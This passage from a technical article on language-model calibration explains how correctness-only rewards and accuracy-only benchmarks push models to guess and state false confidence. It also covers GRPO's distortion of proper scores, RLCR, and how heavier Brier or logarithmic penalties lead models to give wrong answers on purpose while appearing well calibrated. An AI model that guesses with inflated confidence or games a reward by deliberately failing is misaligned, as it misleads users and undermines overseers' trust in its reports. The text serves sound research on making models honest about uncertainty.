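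The same holds when the reward comes from human raters, because with any reward for a finished answer, the expected reward changes linearly with the probability that the model gives that answer. Developers often limit the effect by adding a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model.

### Why calibrated tokens don't give calibrated percentages

Even a pretrained model with perfect token probabilities can write badly calibrated percentages. When people write "I'm 95% sure", they are describing their own knowledge. Suppose people who give a date and add a percentage write "95%" nine times out of ten. A model then gets the best logarithmic score by giving "95%" a probability of 90% when a percentage follows a date. This is true however often the model's own dates are wrong, because the score doesn't compare the percentage with the model's accuracy.

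This may be why overconfidence in writing doesn't start with reinforcement learning. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of it in pretrained models as well as in models after reinforcement learning. The idea that models start out calibrated and lose calibration in later training fits their token probabilities better than their verbalized confidence.

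A similar gap appears when a model states a fact without any percentage. Suppose a calibrated model has never seen a certain person's birthday, so it gives each date a probability of about 1 in 365. If it then states one of those dates as fact, it will be wrong about 364 times out of 365.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such errors should be, using an idea from Alan Turing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is an estimate of how likely the next item is to be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be new to the model. A calibrated model that gives a date whenever people would have given one gets nearly all of these wrong. Country capitals appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

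The model could avoid such errors by writing "I don't know", but people who write about someone's birthday usually go on to give the date, so a model that admits ignorance departs from the probabilities it learned in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model that doesn't make things up should be poorly calibrated in this narrow sense. A loss of token calibration is therefore not bad in itself. Its effect depends on whether later training moves the model toward admitting ignorance or toward guessing.

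### The guessing incentive

Rewarding only correct answers pushes a language model toward guessing. "I don't know" earns 0, while a random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 on average. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore earns more on average than admitting ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on his work with Kalai, Vempala blames this incentive for destroying the calibration of pretrained models.

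The tests that developers use to compare models have the same flaw. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even under that test's grading instructions, "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer with factual errors. A developer who picks the version of a model with the best test scores will tend to pick one that guesses, whatever reward was used to train it.

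Two small OpenAI models from 2025 show how this affects a ranking. Kalai and colleagues gave both models SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, first as usual and then with a note that only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
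| o4-mini | Only correct answers earn credit | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Only correct answers earn credit | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

By accuracy, the usual measure, o4-mini was the better model, but it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When the instructions encouraged guessing, GPT-5-mini got at least as many questions right as o4-mini. The questions it had declined before then were mostly ones it was likely to get wrong. It was right on 43% of the questions it first answered, but guessing on nearly all the others raised its accuracy by only 5.8 points, which suggests that roughly 9% of those guesses were right.

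These results show that scoring models on accuracy rewards guessing, but they don't show how much of today's overconfidence this incentive has caused. Measuring that would require comparing two models whose training differed only in the reward. Other rewards may contribute, including user approval, which can favor confident answers.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to make errors cost something and to announce the cost in the question. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. A model with probability p of being right then expects

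p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

from answering. This is positive only if p is above t.

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3. At 90% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. At 60% confidence, it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should say "I don't know". At 75%, both choices have the same expected score. The table shows how the expected score from answering changes with the threshold.

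| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

This rule, with a threshold of two thirds, applied to the small Qwen2.5 models that could answer or pass and scored −2 for a wrong answer.

Many school exams have long penalized wrong answers, but telling the model the penalty is newer. Without that information, a model can't adjust its answers to how much harm an error would do, and a single fixed penalty would make it too cautious for some purposes and too bold for others.

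In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested the rule on four of the best models at the time. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and withholds its answer if it judges the two to conflict. The table gives accuracy under ordinary grading and the average score on questions with a stated penalty of 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with penalty | Score with penalty and safeguard |
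|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

For every model, the safeguard lowered accuracy but raised the score under the penalty, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

All four models declined more questions as the announced threshold rose, but they still answered far too many. With penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by never answering. The models understood the rule well enough to respond to it, but they misjudged how likely they were to be right.

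Kalai and colleagues propose the rule for grading tests, but a developer could also use it as a training reward. Its main limitation is that it reveals little about a model's confidence, since under a 75% threshold an answer looks the same whether the model is 76% or 99% sure. Averaging the rule over many thresholds removes this limitation and gives a scoring rule for stated probabilities.

### How a training algorithm can spoil a proper score

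A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee calibration if the training algorithm distorts the scores. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found such a distortion in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm.

For each question, GRPO has the model write a group of responses and gives each one a reward. It then calculates

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

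and makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Subtracting the mean is harmless, because it only compares each response with the others. The trouble comes from the division.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model writes two forecasts, 70% and 80%. Both are scored against the same outcome, and the reward is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so higher is better.

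| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 70% | 30% | |
| Reward for saying 70% | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 |
| Reward for saying 80% | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.639 |
| Advantage of 80%, mean subtracted | +0.067 | −0.203 | −0.014 |
| Advantage of 80%, after division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

When only the mean is subtracted, the forecast of 80% gains a little if the event happens and loses three times as much if it doesn't. It loses on average, so training discourages it. The division makes the gain and the loss equal. The more extreme forecast then gains on average because the event happens more often than not, so training encourages it. The same would happen with 98% and 99%. The Brier score would give the same +1 and −1, so switching to another proper rule wouldn't help in this example.

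In larger groups, the distortion depends on how the forecasts are spread. Bereket and Leskovec show that the average advantage of a forecast is approximately

p × (r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) × (r₀ − μ₀)/σ₀

Here p is the true chance of the event. When the event happens, r₁ is the forecast's reward, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. When it doesn't, the same quantities are r₀, μ₀ and σ₀. If the forecasts are spread evenly from 1% to 99%, the two standard deviations are about equal and dividing by them does no harm. Once most forecasts are above 50%, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for it. This pushes the forecasts higher, which increases the difference between σ₀ and σ₁ and makes the distortion worse.

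Leaving out the division fixes this. The average advantage for a group of G responses is then (G − 1)/G times its true value. With four responses, that factor is three quarters for every forecast, which changes the size of the training steps but not their direction.

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of a "yes". Their model was only a table of the probabilities of giving each forecast from 1% to 99%. After training with ordinary GRPO, it forecast 1% for every category with a true chance below one half and 99% for every category above it. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in cells, and tested it on genes it hadn't seen in training. Two other training algorithms, PPO and RLOO, don't divide by the standard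 deviation.

| Algorithm | ECE, artificial data | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Accuracy here is the share of forecasts that fall on the correct side of 50%. It hardly differs between the algorithms, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

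The evidence is strong for forecasts of chance events, where the algebra, the artificial data and the gene experiments all give the same result. It is less direct for a model's confidence in its own answers, because one group can contain both right and wrong answers. The responses then no longer share a single outcome, and the distortion may differ in size. The result also does not explain overconfidence after correctness-only training, where the stated confidence has no effect on the reward. It is mainly a warning for developers who add a scoring rule to an existing GRPO setup.

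### How often leading models guess in late 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a set of difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't right, including partial answers and refusals. A model that always admitted ignorance would score 0%, and one that always guessed would score close to 100%.

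The rates for OpenAI's models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Those for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
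| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

Training a powerful model therefore does not have to make it guess often. Google's models guessed less without scoring poorly overall. In October, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest overall score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This scoring method is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50%.

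Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken the lead with a score of 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must get about 12% wrong and leave about 9% unanswered or partly answered. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding. But a given hallucination rate produces fewer false statements when a model knows more. A model that knew only 40% of the answers and guessed wrong on a fifth of the rest would also get 12% of all the questions wrong. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, Fable 5.2 would still score 79 − 36 = 43, well above the zero for never answering.

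Wrong answers have become much rarer relative to right ones. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. The current version is harder because the firm removed questions that most models could answer.

A model that often guesses may still give itself a low chance of being right, so we need its stated probabilities to tell whether it is overconfident. Kalai and colleagues report that in mid-2025 most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. All of them got less than 30% right, so errors that large mean they stated high confidence in most of their wrong answers.

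More recent measurements are mixed. In 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was far too confident about open conjectures, but it had picked problems it expected to solve, which favors problems where it had overestimated its chances. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in *ConfidenceBench*, also from 2026.

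## Rewards that score a model's stated confidence

A reward for correctness alone gives a model no incentive to state its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues added a Brier penalty to this reward in their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

### One round of training

The model gets a question, sometimes with paragraphs to read, and writes a response in four parts: its reasoning, an answer, a discussion of how the answer might be wrong, and a confidence. A program compares the answer with a stored one and marks it right or wrong, regardless of the stated confidence. A formula then combines the mark and the confidence into a reward for the whole response, including the reasoning.

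Tan and colleagues tested many such formulas in 2026. Before each update, they had the model write eight responses to each of 64 questions. Most runs lasted 150 to 500 updates.

Suppose a model gets 70% of a certain kind of question right. Under RLCR, its responses to those questions earn 0.49 on average when they state 70% confidence, and 0.45 when they state 50% or 90%. Over many rounds of training, responses that state 70% become more common, even though nobody tells the model what confidence it should have stated.

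### Why RLCR rewards both accuracy and calibration

Let x be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let c be the stated confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The RLCR reward is

x − (c − x)²

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c².

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.60 |
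| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 1.40 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 1.80 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 2.00 |

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p(1 − (1 − c)²) − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The stated confidence c appears only in the last term, which is zero when c equals p and lowers the reward otherwise. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating p, which earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance, giving the first with calibrated confidence earns 0.49 on average, compared with 0.09 for the second.

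Strictly speaking, p is the chance that the grader marks the answer right. If the answer key has errors, the model scores best when its stated confidence allows for them.

RLCR also changes the gap in reward between right and wrong answers. Under a correctness-only reward, the gap is always 1. Under RLCR it is 2c, so it shrinks as the stated confidence falls. This gives the model little incentive to improve on questions it nearly always gets wrong. Raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% adds 0.01 to the expected correctness-only reward but only 0.0003 to the expected RLCR reward.

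### Rewards that favor deliberate failure

The correctness term is necessary because a model can get a perfect Brier score by writing gibberish and stating 0% confidence. The Weather Bureau's monthly printouts scored stations on the Brier score alone, but forecasters can't make it rain to improve their scores. They could game the score in a similar way only if they chose where to forecast, since saying 0% every day in a desert scores almost perfectly.

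Adding a reward for correctness prevents this only if the Brier penalty isn't too heavy. Suppose a developer who cares a lot about calibration doubles it, making the reward x − 2(c − x)². The best confidence is still p. The expected Brier penalty is then p(1 − p) before doubling, so the expected reward is

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

When a model has a 30% chance of success, an attempt with calibrated confidence earns −0.12 on average, while failing deliberately and stating 0% confidence earns 0. Failing on purpose earns more whenever the chance of success is below 50%.

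The logarithmic score causes the same problem. If a right answer earns 1 + ln c and a wrong one earns ln(1 − c), deliberately failing earns more on average than any attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success. The table shows what a calibrated attempt earns on average under each reward. Deliberate failure at 0% confidence always earns 0.

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Brier score alone | RLCR | Correctness with doubled Brier penalty | Correctness with logarithmic score |
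|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

All of these rewards except the correctness-only one give the model a reason to state its true chance of success. A developer who checked only whether a reward was proper would miss the problem.

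### The general condition

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards are safe from this kind of exploitation. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They assume that both change smoothly with c, and prove that a reward is safe exactly when it meets two requirements:

- There is a function k(c), never negative, such that f has slope (1 − c)k(c) and g has slope −c × k(c).
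- As the stated confidence approaches 0%, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The slopes make the reward proper. If the chance of success is p, the slope of the expected reward as c changes is

p(1 − c)k(c) − (1 − p)c × k(c) = (p − c)k(c)

This is never negative when c is below p and never positive when c is above p, so no confidence does better than p. If k(c) is always positive, every other confidence does worse.

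The other requirement ensures that the model gains by trying to answer correctly. A calibrated model's expected reward is p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p). When p rises, the effects of the change in stated confidence cancel out, so the slope of the expected reward is f(p) − g(p). Greater accuracy therefore never lowers the expected reward as long as a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every confidence. Since f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, this condition only needs to be checked at 0%.

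The reward with the doubled Brier penalty fails this check, because a right answer at 0% confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. RLCR only just passes, because both answers earn 0, and any heavier Brier penalty would fail. Correctness-only training also passes, with k(c) equal to zero everywhere, but it does nothing to improve calibration.

The logarithmic score fails at any weight, because it gives a right answer at 0% confidence an infinite penalty. Damani and colleagues had already noted this and shown that proper rules with bounded scores can work. A developer can bound the logarithmic score by keeping the confidence above zero. Tan and colleagues counted a stated 0% as 1/202, or about 0.5%, and multiplied the logarithmic term by about 0.19. A right answer at the lowest confidence then earns 0, and a wrong one earns slightly less.

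### Deliberate failure in practice

Tan and colleagues trained three small open models: Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (4 billion), and Gemma 4 E2B. They used two sets of math problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, and two versions of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation to keep the training algorithm from distorting the results.

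When the reward was only the Brier or logarithmic score, the models almost completely stopped giving right answers, and none got more than about 1% right overall on any set. Yet Qwen 2.5's expected calibration error was only about 0.005, mostly because a stated 0% was counted as 0.5%. Judged by calibration error alone, a model that had learned to give wrong answers on purpose would look almost perfectly calibrated.

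The doubled Brier penalty had a less obvious effect, which was clearest on the modified HotpotQA. Each question originally came with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant. The researchers removed two irrelevant paragraphs from each easy question, one relevant and one irrelevant paragraph from each medium question, and both relevant paragraphs from each hard question. The table shows the share of correct answers after training.

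| Model | Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | Doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen 3 | Correctness only | 66.6% | 43.4% | 21.3% |
| Qwen 3 | RLCR | 66.4% | 39.8% | 18.9% |
| Qwen 3 | Doubled Brier penalty | 64.9% | 32.2% | 13.8% |
| Gemma 4 | Correctness only | 63.5% | 38.9% | 16.9% |
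| Gemma 4 | RLCR | 64.5% | 40.1% | 21.0% |
| Gemma 4 | Doubled Brier penalty | 60.8% | 21.9% | 6.7% |

The losses were proportionally largest on the hard questions, as the algebra predicts. With the doubled penalty, Gemma 4 gave about 6% fewer right answers than with RLCR on easy questions and 68% fewer on hard ones. Tan and colleagues warn that this kind of failure can go unnoticed if a model's overall accuracy rises during training.

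The algebra was a poor guide to where the problem would appear, however. With the doubled penalty, Qwen 2.5 lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on BigMath and on the original HotpotQA, but fell from 42% to almost zero on DeepMath. (Qwen 3's results on DeepMath are hard to interpret because many of its responses had the wrong format.)

The models' starting accuracy may explain part of this. With the doubled penalty, a right answer earns 4c − 1 more than a wrong one, so it earns less when the stated confidence c is below 25%. Qwen 2.5 began with 16% of its DeepMath answers right, so learning to state accurate confidence would have taken its stated confidence below 25%, where wrong answers earn more. On the original HotpotQA it began at 44%, well above that threshold. But it began at 8% on the hardest third of BigMath and still improved to 32%, so starting accuracy can't be the whole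 explanation. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses the model already produces, and the model may not have given up on those problems often enough for training to reinforce it.

### When giving up is useful

Some of these deliberate failures were responses such as "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which many users would prefer to a bad guess. Tan and colleagues used a separate language model to judge whether Qwen 3 had declined to answer. Qwen 3's responses to the hard questions in the modified HotpotQA divided as follows.

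| Reward | Right | Declined | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.4% | 26.6% | 62.0% |
| Correctness only | 21.3% | 6.0% | 72.7% |
| RLCR | 18.9% | 25.1% | 56.1% |
| Doubled Brier penalty | 13.8% | 52.6% | 33.6% |
| Correctness with logarithmic score | 10.5% | 66.4% | 23.1% |

Correctness-only training nearly eliminated declining to answer, while RLCR left it about as common as before. This fits RLCR's weak incentive to guess when the answer is unlikely to be right, since a guess with a 5% chance of success earns only 0.0025 more on average than declining with 0% confidence.

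Compared with correctness-only training, the doubled penalty cut wrong answers by more than half and right answers by about a third. That tradeoff is good for some uses, but a developer who doubled the penalty to improve calibration would not have chosen it and might not notice it. With the same reward, Qwen 2.5 stopped attempting DeepMath problems altogether.

### Rewards that lean toward overconfidence or underconfidence

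Rewards that meet the general condition can still differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence relative to underconfidence. If the right confidence is 70%, stating either 50% or 90% lowers a model's average reward under RLCR by 0.04. Another reward that meets the condition gives a model with stated confidence c a score of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Its average is also highest at 70%, but stating 50% lowers it by 0.05 and stating 90% lowers it by 0.13. Under this second reward, a model that can't tell its exact chance of success therefore does better by erring on the low side.

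Tan and colleagues built a series of safe rewards, from ones that favor erring high to ones that favor erring low. The table shows Qwen 2.5's mean confidence minus its accuracy, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence. The last row gives the result for the reward just described.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | Modified HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +32 | +57 | +55 |
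| Strong lean toward overconfidence | +18 | +8 | +23 |
| Moderate lean toward overconfidence | +4 | +1 | +1 |
| RLCR | +2 | −1 | +6 |
| Moderate lean toward underconfidence | −4 | −4 | +6 |
| Strongest lean toward underconfidence | +1 | −3 | +5 |

The overall trend is as intended, but most of it comes from the top two rows. The other rewards follow the intended order only in part, and on the modified HotpotQA, even the reward that most strongly favors underconfidence left the model overconfident. These rewards therefore give only crude control over whether a model errs toward overconfidence or underconfidence.

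Rewards that favor underconfidence can also reduce accuracy. Qwen 2.5 got 26% of its DeepMath answers right under the reward that favored underconfidence most strongly, compared with 41% under RLCR. This may be because that reward gives even less than RLCR for being right at low confidence. At a stated confidence of 20%, a right answer earns 0.22 more than a wrong one, compared with 0.40 under RLCR.

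A model's average confidence can be close to its accuracy even if the model hasn't fully learned how hard each question is. After RLCR training on BigMath, Qwen 2.5 was only 2 percentage points overconfident overall. But on the easiest third of the problems, its confidence averaged 86% and its accuracy was 95%, while on the hardest third, its confidence averaged 50% and its accuracy was 31%. The reward is highest when the confidence fits each question, but the model had only partly learned to do this.

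### The same rewards from averaged penalties

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the RLCR reward differently, starting from Kalai and colleagues' rule for scoring tests. That rule gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer at threshold t.

That penalty becomes very large as t approaches 100%, so they rescaled the rule. Multiplying each score by 2(1 − t) and then adding 2t − 1 gives 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The rescaling doesn't change when the model should answer at any threshold.

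Now suppose the model always gives an answer and a confidence c, and a user with threshold t accepts the answer only if c is at least t. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a share c of users accept the answer and the others treat it as "I don't know". Users who reject the answer contribute the average of 2t − 1 over the thresholds from c to 1, multiplied by their share of 1 − c, which comes to c − c². The average reward is therefore

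right answer: c + (c − c²) = 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −c + (c − c²) = −c²

These are the two RLCR rewards. For example, when the model states 70% confidence in a right answer, users who accept it contribute 0.70 and those who reject it contribute 0.21, for a total of 0.91.

Without the rescaling, the same average gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Of these rewards, this one leans most strongly toward underconfidence, because high thresholds keep their very large penalties, which fall only on models that state high confidence.

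Developers can also give some thresholds more weight than others. Tan and colleagues proved that every safe reward is such a weighted average, plus one fixed amount for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong answers. Choosing a safe reward therefore means deciding which users' thresholds matter most. For example, Wu and colleagues give extra weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%, which leads to a bounded version of the logarithmic score.

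Averaging over thresholds also solved a problem with Wu and colleagues' first approach, which announced a random threshold with each question and penalized wrong answers accordingly. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way on math problems, the threshold hardly affected how often the model declined to answer. It declined too often even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carried no penalty. They attribute this to a noisy training signal, since each response is scored at only one random threshold. If the model states its confidence instead, the reward can cover every threshold at once, and each user can decide later how much confidence to require.

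### Training confidence without rewarding the answer

Another way to avoid deliberate failure is to train only the stated confidence. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with supervised training, which adjusts a model directly to reduce a measured error.

The model first writes an answer, and a grader marks it right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0). When the model is about to write its confidence, ConfTuner reads off the probability it gives to each whole number from 0 to 100 and rescales these probabilities to add up to one. If qᵢ is the probability of writing the number i, the error to reduce is

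Σ qᵢ(y − i/100)²

Suppose the model would write "90" with probability 60% and "50" with probability 40%. If the answer is wrong, the average squared error is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.586. Training then makes "90" less likely, because its squared error of 0.81 is above this average, and shifts probability toward lower numbers. If the answer is right, the average is 0.106 and training shifts probability toward higher numbers.

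Over many answers with a chance p of being right, the average error is

Σ qᵢ(i/100 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expected penalty is smallest when the model always writes the whole number closest to 100p, where p is its chance of being right. A model with a two-thirds chance of being right should therefore always write "67".

ConfTuner adjusts the model's stated confidence after the answer is written, so the answer doesn't depend on the confidence, just as tomorrow's rain doesn't depend on the forecast. The model therefore can't improve its score by giving wrong answers on purpose. But ConfTuner also doesn't reward better answers, whereas RLCR trains the answers and the confidence together.

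ConfTuner gets more information from each answer than reinforcement learning does. Under RLCR, a response that states 90% earns a reward for that number only, so the model has to state other numbers in other responses to discover whether they earn more. ConfTuner calculates the error for all 101 numbers at once. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Narrow Decision Models* that, for classification tasks with known labels, minimizing a proper score directly leads to the same best solution as rewarding it, without the random variation from sampling.

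ConfTuner reduced calibration error on HotpotQA in all three models that Li and colleagues trained, though one remained badly overconfident. The method needs access to the model's weights and next-token probabilities, so outsiders can't apply it directly to most leading models.

Some reinforcement learning already includes a separate forecaster. The PPO algorithm trains a second network, called the critic, to predict the reward that the model's response will get. If the reward depends only on correctness, this prediction estimates the chance that the answer is right, and the critic learns it by minimizing squared error, as in the Brier score. Wu and colleagues used the critic's final prediction as a confidence estimate and found it surprisingly competitive with stated confidence. Because the critic doesn't write the answer, it can't improve its score by making the answer wrong. Users see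 its estimate only if the developer keeps the critic running after training.

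## How well trained confidence tracks accuracy

In theory, RLCR gives the highest reward to a model that picks its best answer and states the true chance that the answer is right. Damani and colleagues tested whether training produces this behavior. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with RLCR and another with a correctness-only reward, both on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Two thirds of the questions lacked one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them.

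The test used 1,000 new questions, each with both paragraphs. Before training, the model got 39.7% right and had an expected calibration error of 0.53. Correctness-only training raised accuracy to 63.0%, but the model's stated confidence was nearly 100% on almost every question, so its calibration error of 0.37 equaled its share of wrong answers. The RLCR copy got 62.1% right with a calibration error of 0.03.

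The reward did more to improve calibration than the written discussion of possible mistakes that RLCR asks for. When the RLCR model was told to skip this discussion, its calibration error rose only to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the model rewarded only for correctness to write such a discussion lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Results across models

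*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reran RLCR on three models and tested an extension of it. Under RL-ARC, the model states one confidence for its reasoning and another for its answer. The reward is RLCR's minus a penalty. For right answers, the penalty grows with the gap between the two confidences, and for wrong answers it grows with the confidence in the reasoning.

| Experiment | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
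|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, math | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B, math | Correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 0.60 |
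| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B, math | Correctness only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B, math | Correctness only | 59.5% | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| | RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, math | Correctness only | 60.8% | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.08 | 0.95 |

The math results come from different tests, so accuracy can be compared only within an experiment. Wu and colleagues' figures are for the 2025 AIME, a US high school competition, and use a smoothed version of the calibration error.

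Rewarding accurate confidence lowered the calibration error in all six experiments, though by very different amounts. ConfTuner, which trains only the stated confidence, had similarly uneven results. Li and colleagues found that training on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which took four minutes on four graphics cards, cut the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.48 to 0.04. Ministral 8B's error fell from 0.68 to 0.10, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell only from 0.63 to 0.42.

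### Two kinds of improvement

A model can lower its calibration error by stating lower confidence on average, without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Lee and Lee tested how much of RL-ARC's improvement in calibration came from matching confidence to particular answers and how much came from lowering confidence overall. They randomly shuffled the confidences that Qwen2.5-7B stated after RL-ARC training among its answers, which removes any link between a particular confidence and a particular answer. On math, the calibration error was 0.40 after correctness-only training, 0.18 after RL-ARC, and 0.19 with the shuffled confidences. On other subjects, the figures were 0.50, 0.16 and 0.19. More than 90% of the improvement remained after shuffling, so nearly all of it came from lower confidence overall, though Lee and Lee emphasize that the real confidences did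 better than the shuffled ones.

Their RLCR version of the same model behaved much like a forecaster who always gives the base rate. It solved 90% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, with a calibration error of 0.24, and 7% of the 2024 AIME problems, with an error of 0.57. These figures imply an average confidence of about 66% on the easy problems and 64% on the very hard ones. Its calibration error averaged 0.20 over all eleven tests, and stating 64% confidence in every answer would have done just as well.

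After RL-ARC training, Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.03 on both GSM8K, where it got 94% right, and Big-Math, where it got 77% right. Its average confidence must therefore have been higher on GSM8K, the easier set.

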